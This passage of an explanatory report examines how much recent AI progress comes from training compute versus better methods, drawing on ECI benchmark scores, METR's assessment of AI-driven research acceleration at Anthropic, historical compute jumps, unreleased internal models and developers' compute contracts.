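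Benchmark scores can capture those improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated the abilities of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. It calculated these abilities without using the models' release dates or training compute, so it could compare ability with compute without assuming a relationship between them. Its estimates of method progress were higher than those of earlier studies, but broadly consistent with them.

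Benchmark scores can also mislead because developers concentrate on different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. If developers concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test most, methods will appear to improve faster than they do for general work.

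People who follow the companies closely give figures of a similar size or higher. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assumes that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. With compute growing 4.5-fold, this leaves 3.3-fold for better methods. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year. In the table above, raising the yearly gain from threefold to tenfold lowers the value of ten times more compute from 5.3 to 3.6 points.

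### Methods that help only in large runs

Many techniques save a different proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones, but these estimates treat the saving as a fixed multiplier. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A slightly steeper scaling curve can produce such a difference. If reducible loss falls as C^(−*p*) with the old method and as C^(−*q*) with the new one, the saving grows in proportion to C^(*q*/*p* − 1). When *q* is 11% larger than *p*, each tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by about 29%. Over five tenfold increases, a 1.1-fold saving becomes about fourfold.

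Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025). The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT researchers removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Together they explain a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

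Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. When the researchers trained both designs at several scales, the transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. By extrapolating this advantage to the large models of 2023, the researchers could explain a total gain of 6,930-fold. Someone training a small model in 2023 would have gained far less from eleven years of research than someone training a large one.

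The finding matters for the debate over an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress feeds on itself. Forecasters often estimate whether this could happen from a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of method efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest models, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Researchers measured past efficiency gains while training runs were growing, and the larger runs increased the benefit of existing methods. During an explosion driven by software alone, compute would grow very slowly relative to methods, so the same discoveries would yield less. Estimates of *r* based on past data would therefore be too high.

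Davidson accepts the argument but expects the error to be small. To show why, he returns to the company whose training runs grew from 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose it also trained a smaller model with its 2026 methods and 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and found that its 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The better methods would then reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at the 2025 scale, compared with 3.3 at the 2026 scale.

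Compute's share of the year's progress changes as well:

| Scale at which the company compares methods | Credit to methods | Credit to compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2026) | 3.3× | 3× | 48% |
| 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2025) | 2.5× | 4× | 60% |

Effective compute grows tenfold in both rows. The rows differ because a factor of 1.33 appears only when the company has both the new methods and the larger run, and that factor can be counted under either. A forecaster can choose between the rows by specifying which methods the extra compute will be used with. Tripling compute triples effective compute with the old methods and quadruples it with the new ones. Without extra compute, the new methods would have increased effective compute 2.5-fold.

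Measuring more often reduces the disagreement. If the company compared methods every four months, and compute and methods both improved steadily, the two calculations would differ by about 10% over the year instead of 33%. Davidson thinks companies probably do measure every few months, and asks them to publish the results. The MIT researchers studied eleven years, during which training compute grew enormously, so they could find a very large effect even if it isn't a serious problem in year-to-year estimates.

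### Compute as fuel for experiments

Holding methods fixed clearly defines compute's effect, but it leaves out researchers' need for compute to find better methods, which is one of the main reasons developers buy it.

In an invented example, a developer whose methods improve threefold a year gets ten times more compute, which it uses to make its largest training run ten times larger and to run ten times more experiments. The extra experiments raise its method progress to fourfold a year. After one year, the effective compute of its largest run is about 13 times what it would have been without the added compute, compared with 10 times from the larger run alone. After three years, its methods have improved 64-fold instead of 27-fold. The benefit of faster research would accumulate in this way for as long as the developer kept up the experiments.

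Experiments at large scale are especially valuable if many methods help only in large runs. Under the scaling-law constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, a method that saves 10% of compute lowers the loss of a 10²⁰ FLOP run by only about 0.5%. Researchers could easily mistake this for the effect of a slightly better learning rate. They might also discard a method that does nothing at that scale but would help a lot in the final run. A developer that can run tests at 10²⁴ FLOP will find some of these methods, but a hundred such tests use as much compute as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

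Developers also use compute to produce training data, by having existing models write text and problems for new ones, and to run the AI agents that now write much of the code for experiments. An improvement attributed to "better data" or "AI assistance" therefore comes partly from compute that is not included in the new model's training total.

Running more experiments won't speed up research proportionally, because a laboratory eventually runs short of good ideas to test or people to interpret the results, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. No public data show how much faster a laboratory improves its methods when it has ten times more compute for experiments, which leaves a large gap in any estimate of how much compute contributes to progress.

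### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, but IT之家 attributes the disclosure to Kaplan.

This is a small amount of compute by the standards of 2026, at most five times what GPT-4 used three years earlier. Extending the old trend in training compute from GPT-4 to the summer of 2026 gives 20 to 50 times more. The largest data centre of May 2026 could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two days if its chips averaged a third of their peak speed.

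Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 on their original scale, which corresponds to an ECI of about 125. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in September 2026, about 37 points higher. If Fable 5 was among the models below the limit, it used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4. Even if a tenfold increase in compute is worth 9.2 points, the highest value in the first table, a fivefold increase explains only about 6 of the 37 points. By this rough calculation, at least 31 or so points must have come from something other than additional compute.

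Anthropic has not said which models were below the limit, so this calculation may not apply to Fable 5. "Methods" would also have to include everything except the FLOP of the training run, such as better data and longer reasoning when the model answers. If Anthropic used a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total would omit compute that contributed to its performance.

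As 机器之心 summarises it, Kaplan explains this by saying that better methods now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need a lot of it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the laws' strictest duties could miss some of the most capable models if they were trained with less compute. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

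The disclosure shows that Anthropic could make rapid progress without a larger run while its methods were improving unusually fast, but it doesn't show that a larger run would be a waste.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that period comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. According to thezvi, the data included scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different kinds of training, and past efficiency gains in pretraining and RL.

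METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate from AECI scores was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

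METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a number METR calls very uncertain.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI use accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress. That share would be only 18% with an acceleration of 1.3, and 53% with an acceleration of 3. Compute also still contributes. If it supplied 0.6 of the old pace and still supplies the same amount, its share has fallen from 60% to 30% because everything else sped up.

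Doubling the total pace without faster compute growth also requires methods to improve much more than twice as fast. If Anthropic's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its methods used to improve 2.8-fold a year, and AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, then the doubled pace means its methods now improve about 36-fold a year. A 1.3-fold acceleration would require only about a sixfold yearly improvement. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch, 2026), a German reprint of the report's opening, shows that the METR team itself thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on compute. A 36-fold yearly gain is so far outside the historical range that some of the measured acceleration may come from the AECI scale or from a shift of effort towards the skills it tests.

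METR also considered informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It gave these answers little weight because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Staff said that AI mostly assists their research and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

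The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation after the report came out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI did. AI coding agents, which people credit for the later speed-up, were too weak in 2024 to explain the earlier one.

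This explanation fits the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers together. METR also accepts that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow. But METR saw Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training and still ruled out faster compute growth, so a late increase in RL compute is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, though better RL methods could. The explanation also accounts less well for any further acceleration during 2026, of which METR saw some signs.

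Readers can't settle this or check the 80% themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on hidden evidence. It also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as Boston 25 News reports in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

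OpenAI's pretraining losses are a second case of rapid change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Given the scaling exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues and a starting loss of 0.90, the later pace implies that effective compute in pretraining grew 7-fold a year if the loss floor is 0.30, and almost 120-fold if it is 0.60. At the earlier pace, it grew only 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year.

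METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but OpenAI attributes only part of its own to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who said that more efficient use of compute seems to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Outsiders could work out how much OpenAI's methods had improved if it published the training compute behind its models' losses, but it has not.

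METR found no sign that methods, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously bottleneck Anthropic over the next 12 months. It changed its mind several times as it learned more, and is not confident in this conclusion.

### What ten times more effective compute buys

Greenblatt offers a way to turn effective compute into something more familiar than loss or index points. He wanted to picture the first year after AI systems take over AI research entirely, when he thinks effective compute might grow a millionfold. His estimate applies to AI systems that already match top human professionals. For each tenfold increase in effective compute, Redwood Research suggests that a developer could get all of the following together:

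- three times as many copies of the AI running at once
- copies that work 1.25 times as fast
- a gain in skill equal to moving up 20-fold in the ranking of a human profession, or about 1.2 standard deviations

More copies and higher speed together give 3.75 times as much work, before counting the gain in skill.

The two measures of skill, rank and standard deviations, agree only over part of the range. In a profession of 2 million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 45,500th. Improving their rank 20-fold moves them to about 2,300th, while gaining 1.2 standard deviations moves them to about 1,400th. For someone who starts at three standard deviations, or about 2,700th, the same gains lead to 135th and 27th, respectively. Greenblatt thinks rank may be the more accurate measure near the top of the human range, but that beyond this range it predicts progress that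 is too slow.

He bases the figure of 1.2 partly on human exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school test, and 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of a test for graduate school. He guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. On competitive programming and AIME, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the previous model. Rougher comparisons suggest larger gains of 2 to 6 standard deviations. These draw on the relation between brain size and intelligence in people and on the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

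None of this tests greater skill, extra copies and higher speed together. GPT-4 was more skilled than GPT-3.5, but it was also slower and more expensive to run. o3 had more RL compute than o1, but it also reasoned for longer and could use tools. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and puts huge error bars on the gain in skill. He also warns that AI systems have different strengths from people, so one may far exceed the best human at some parts of a job while only matching good professionals at the rest.

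The estimate is also in effective compute, which grows much faster than compute itself. At Greenblatt's figure of 15-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about ten months. If methods stopped improving and compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the same increase would take about a year and a half.

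## What past jumps in compute delivered and what the public saw

When a developer sharply increases compute from one model to the next, outsiders can treat the increase as a natural experiment and compare the two models. The comparison never isolates the effect of compute, because methods, data and later training also change, and the compute figure is often an estimate. Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware and training time when the developer has disclosed enough, and otherwise infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, nearly as large as some of the increases being studied.

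| Jump | Training compute | What people expected | Measured result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | About 70× (estimate) | A clear step up | Time horizon from 30 seconds (GPT-3.5) to 4 minutes | Nearly three years of better methods |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or "Orion" (February 2025) | 3× to 10× or more (rough estimate) | A model worthy of the name GPT-5 | About 12 index points | Two years of better methods, but no reasoning training |
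| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Opus (never released) | Unknown | Release in 2024 | Nothing public | Reportedly helped to train a smaller model |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 (February 2025) | About 15× (estimate) | A lead to match the compute | No clear lead over rivals | Six months of better methods |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 1.1× in total (estimate) | The same | Not markedly better than smaller rivals | Much more RL |
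| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | Less than 1× (estimate) | About 100× GPT-4's compute | About 13 index points | Heavy RL and built-in reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Undisclosed | The existing trend | Time horizon from 12 hours to at least 16 | A better base model |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Undisclosed | More compute than GPT-4.5 | About 13 index points | Much lower pretraining loss, some design work by AI |

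Index points are ECI points, except that GPT-4.5's score comes from AECI. The two scales agree to within about two points for OpenAI's other models of that period.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shaped what people expect from a new generation of models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4, or three doublings. Both additional compute and better methods contributed. At the historical rate of 2.8-fold a year, almost three years of improvements in methods would have made each FLOP about 17 times as effective. Counting both, GPT-4 had over a thousand times the effective compute of GPT-3. Much of the public saw this progress within a few months, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

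In late 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 (recounted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*). OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5.

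Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of large models gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's total. That number seems to come from benchmark scores, so it is nearly useless here, because a disappointing model would automatically get a low estimate. Epoch AI also guesses that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4, which would suggest at least ten times GPT-4's compute. With 23 months of better methods, a three- to tenfold increase in compute means effective compute grew 20- to 70-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

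GPT-4.5 scored 12 points above GPT-4 after 23 months, an ordinary gain for a step of that size and almost exactly the old pace of 6 points a year. It looked poor because the reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, compared with GPT-4.5's 137. It also fell short at coding, the use that mattered most commercially. Josh You of Epoch AI, interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

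The extra pretraining was useful in principle, because a base model of GPT-4.5's quality could support a far better product once OpenAI had the later training to go with it. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5, released 14 months after GPT-4.5, has a similar pretraining loss but scores about 22 points higher.

OpenAI usually multiplied training compute by about 100 between whole-numbered GPT models, which would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP or more. By You's estimate, such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025 for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Until September 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. New RL methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch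 AI's illustration, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training.

GPT-5 scored about 13 points above GPT-4.5 less than six months later, with a smaller final training run. This is poor evidence that progress no longer needs compute, because the experiments behind GPT-5 grew. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

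Opinions of GPT-5 differed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence". The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that testers with good track records found it incremental, including a mathematician who noticed no improvement in his field. Both reactions make sense because the size of the improvement depended on which model people had used before. Subscribers who already had o3 gained about 3 index points, while free users who had been using GPT-4o gained more than 20 because OpenAI now gave everyone a model that could reason.

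### The largest known runs

xAI made the best-documented large jump since GPT-4. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times Grok 2's compute and 22 times GPT-4's, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month with about a fourteenth as much compute, and Epoch AI counts that model among the state of the art.

Grok 4 came out five months after Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run as of mid-2026 but barely more than Grok 3's, so most of what was new in Grok 4 was reinforcement learning. Testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had more or less tried to force its way to a result with money, because good algorithms are harder to find. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth,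 a lesser example, used more compute than most leading models of its time and did not clearly outperform them.

All of these comparisons are between different companies. Measuring the effect of compute would require comparing Grok 3 with the model xAI would have built with a fifteenth of the compute, and no outsider has seen that model. At the historical rate of method progress, a fourteenfold advantage in compute makes up for being two and a half years behind in methods. Grok 3 roughly matched its rivals, which could therefore mean that the extra compute helped little, or that it helped a great deal and made up for weaker methods.

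### The base models of 2026

Pretraining at the two leading laboratories improved quickly again in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra over nine months. That is about 17 points a year, compared with 14 for the longer trend, but the difference is within the error margins. The Associated Press reports that METR found as much benchmark progress at Anthropic in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

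These jumps are the most impressive in the table, but they are the least informative about compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* credits both research and compute investments without saying how much of either, so nobody can check Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic trained most of its models that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter or less of what xAI had used for Grok 3 the year before. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, who disclosed this, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see their numbers.

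### The dispute over diminishing returns

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described Meta and xAI as two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history and said both had failed. Meta's newest model was good but not great. Elon Musk had just admitted that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Marcus concluded that developers should move on to the approaches he had recommended since 2020, such as systems with explicit models of the world.

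Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the narrower claim that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling, which is now giving way to an "age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In November 2026, a 12-member Stanford panel that included the AI researcher Sara Hooker reached a similar view. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is running short of new high-quality data and has become too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

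Defenders of scaling reply that most of the increases in compute since GPT-4 were too small to produce a visible gain. In the two and a half years after its release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. The estimates in the previous section imply that, with methods held fixed, a tenfold increase adds 3.6 to 9.2 ECI points, a fivefold increase 2.5 to 6.4, and a threefold increase 1.7 to 4.4. A single model's score has a margin of error of two or three points. A developer could therefore get the full gain that scaling laws predict from one of these smaller increases and still have no convincing evidence of it. Several such increases in a row would add up to a visible gain.

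This reply works for GPT-4.5, at least if the lower estimates of its compute are right. It doesn't work for Grok 3, because a 22-fold compute advantage over GPT-4 should have been worth 5 to 12 points by itself. For Grok 3, the defenders blame execution instead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes Meta's results to dysfunction and leadership changes, and notes that xAI was losing key staff and handing its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic because xAI could not use it.

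Poor execution deserves some weight as an explanation in these two cases because there is evidence for it apart from the models' scores, including Musk's own admission. It still calls for some caution, since it can excuse any failed run after the fact. A forecast for a particular developer shouldn't rely on compute alone, because it has to allow for the possibility that a well-funded company will spend billions on a run and get little.

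The 2026 models are the best evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped producing improvements. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But the same models also fit Sutskever's account rather well, because the gains came from companies that had enormous computers and apparently used them more for research than for one gigantic training run. Marcus is right that extra compute did not put Meta or xAI in the lead, but that doesn't mean OpenAI and Anthropic wasted the compute they used for experiments.

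Nobody has publicly tested a pretraining run at 100 times GPT-4's scale with good methods. You's forecast did not expect a run at 10²⁷ FLOP, about half that scale, until 2027. Until a developer publishes the compute and results of a run 100 times GPT-4's scale, the dispute over very large increases in compute will rest on extrapolation.

### Why a real gain may go unnoticed

The simplest reason the public misses an advance is that the developer doesn't release the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the largest advance of that spring, only to selected organisations, citing its ability to hack software. The general public first got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #172*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February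 to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A constant delay makes public models look old but does not change how fast they appear to improve. A delay that grows or shrinks does:

visible gain in a year = true yearly gain × (12 − increase in delay, in months) / 12

If a laboratory's best internal models gain 14 points a year and its release delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees a gain of 10.5 points. If the delay shrinks back to one month over the next year, the public sees a gain of 17.5 points. An outsider would report a slowdown followed by an acceleration, although the laboratory's pace never changed.

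Anthropic's charts show how far its internal models can get ahead of its public ones. On AECI, its internal model of September 2026 outscored Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November as its best public model. Its November internal model scored 4.5 points higher than the September one and 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. If AECI points are worth about the same as ECI points, 6.9 points is half a year of progress at the industry's recent pace, or three months at twice that pace. By contrast, Anthropic released a model at the level of its August internal model within weeks, when Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September.

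These internal models also affect the measured trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Developers don't always explain why they keep a model internal. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic is holding back general release of some newer models until its filters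 against misuse improve. The blog is sceptical of the company's motives and notes that outsiders cannot check its dates.

A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one and release only the smaller one. In distillation, the large model writes training examples for the smaller model or grades its attempts, and the smaller model gains part of the large model's ability. The smaller model is attractive because it is cheaper. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

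Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024, then quietly removed the date from its website. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, and there were reports of disappointing large training runs at all three leading laboratories. SemiAnalysis countered that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data and grade answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI argues that both accounts can be true. If the large model had been dramatically better, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI was doing with a $200-a-month subscription for its strongest version of o1.

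However, Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more ...". Anthropic released two versions of that model, in June and October 2024, so his statement and the SemiAnalysis account could both be true if he meant only the June version. In that case, the public result of a very large training run was an improvement of about 3 AECI points in a mid-sized model. Anyone who counted only the compute used to train the two Sonnets themselves would have attributed that improvement to better methods.

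Even released models can be too capable for existing tests to measure precisely. METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 to 26 months of progress at one doubling every four to seven months, so a year's gain could fall within the margin of error. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower limit of 16 hours, according to an Anthropic essay that 53AI reposted. The essay also says that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months. Any later improvement in that skill won't appear in the score.

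Most people also ask questions that earlier models could already answer. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI was finding that model improvements hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user. Suppose a model answers 98% of someone's everyday questions correctly and its successor answers 99.5%. At five questions a day, the person gets a wrong answer about every 40 days instead of every 10, and may not recognise either one as wrong. In the same year that these users noticed little, the best time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Programmers who used coding agents noticed the difference, but few other people use such tools.

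Some gains fail to reach even expert users. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and that he kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. Unimpressed users may also sometimes be right, because benchmarks may overstate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening.

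### When a small gain looks like a leap

People tend to start using AI for a task at a particular level of reliability, and a modest improvement can carry a model past it. Take a task that needs an hour of a person's time, and suppose that checking the AI's attempt takes 40 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task anyway. With a success rate of *p*, the expected time in minutes is

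40 + 60 × (1 − *p*)

which is less than an hour only if *p* is above two thirds. At 60% the AI costs its user four minutes per task, and at 70% it saves two. Ten percentage points would be an unremarkable gain on a benchmark, but they could take a sensible person from never using the AI for this task to always using it. Much of the apparent leap is then in use. The time saved is still small, and it grows steadily as the success rate improves.

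The effect can be more dramatic on problems with checkable answers, because a developer can run many attempts and needs only one success. If a laboratory gives its model 1,000 tries at each of 100 open math problems, and each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, it should expect to solve about one problem. If a better model raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, it should expect to solve about 63. A benchmark that allowed one try per problem would show a rise from 0.001% to 0.1%, which would be easy to miss.

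OpenAI's run of mathematical results with a new base model resembles this pattern. The new model has a loss of about 0.76, compared with about 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That difference raises the typical probability of the right token from 44% to 47%. OpenAI regards the breakthrough as a capability that emerged from better pretraining, though better RL and more attempts per problem may also have contributed. The company has not published success rates that would show whether the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt rose as suddenly as the number of problems solved.

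A threshold like this can lead forecasters to predict too little progress or too much. In the invented example, extrapolating from the one problem the earlier model solved would miss the jump to 63. Extrapolating from that jump would also fail, because only 37 problems remain for another hundredfold improvement to solve. Forecasters would need to know beforehand how hard the problems are for the next model.

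## How developers decide how much compute to buy

Developers have to guess how useful their next models will be before anyone else does, because they sign contracts for compute a year or more ahead. Once the chips are running, they divide the compute among experiments, training and serving customers. They find out what the resulting model can do only after that.

### Contracts come first

Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A model it trains at the end of 2027 will therefore use mostly capacity it ordered in 2026.

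Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Eight days later, Anthropic raised the commitments figure to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). About half of that is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion within 12 months. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so its revenue has to keep growing to cover even the first year's commitments.

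Much of Anthropic's compute commitments would be hard to undo. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier total of $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of it was non-cancellable, or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers who are supposed to pay for this capacity can leave at any time.

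Buying too little compute also costs money. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than Anthropic's capacity could deliver, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than its long-term capacity. These contracts made up about half its compute bill for the quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term contracts for its operating loss, but it would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for an employee donation programme.

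### Dividing the capacity

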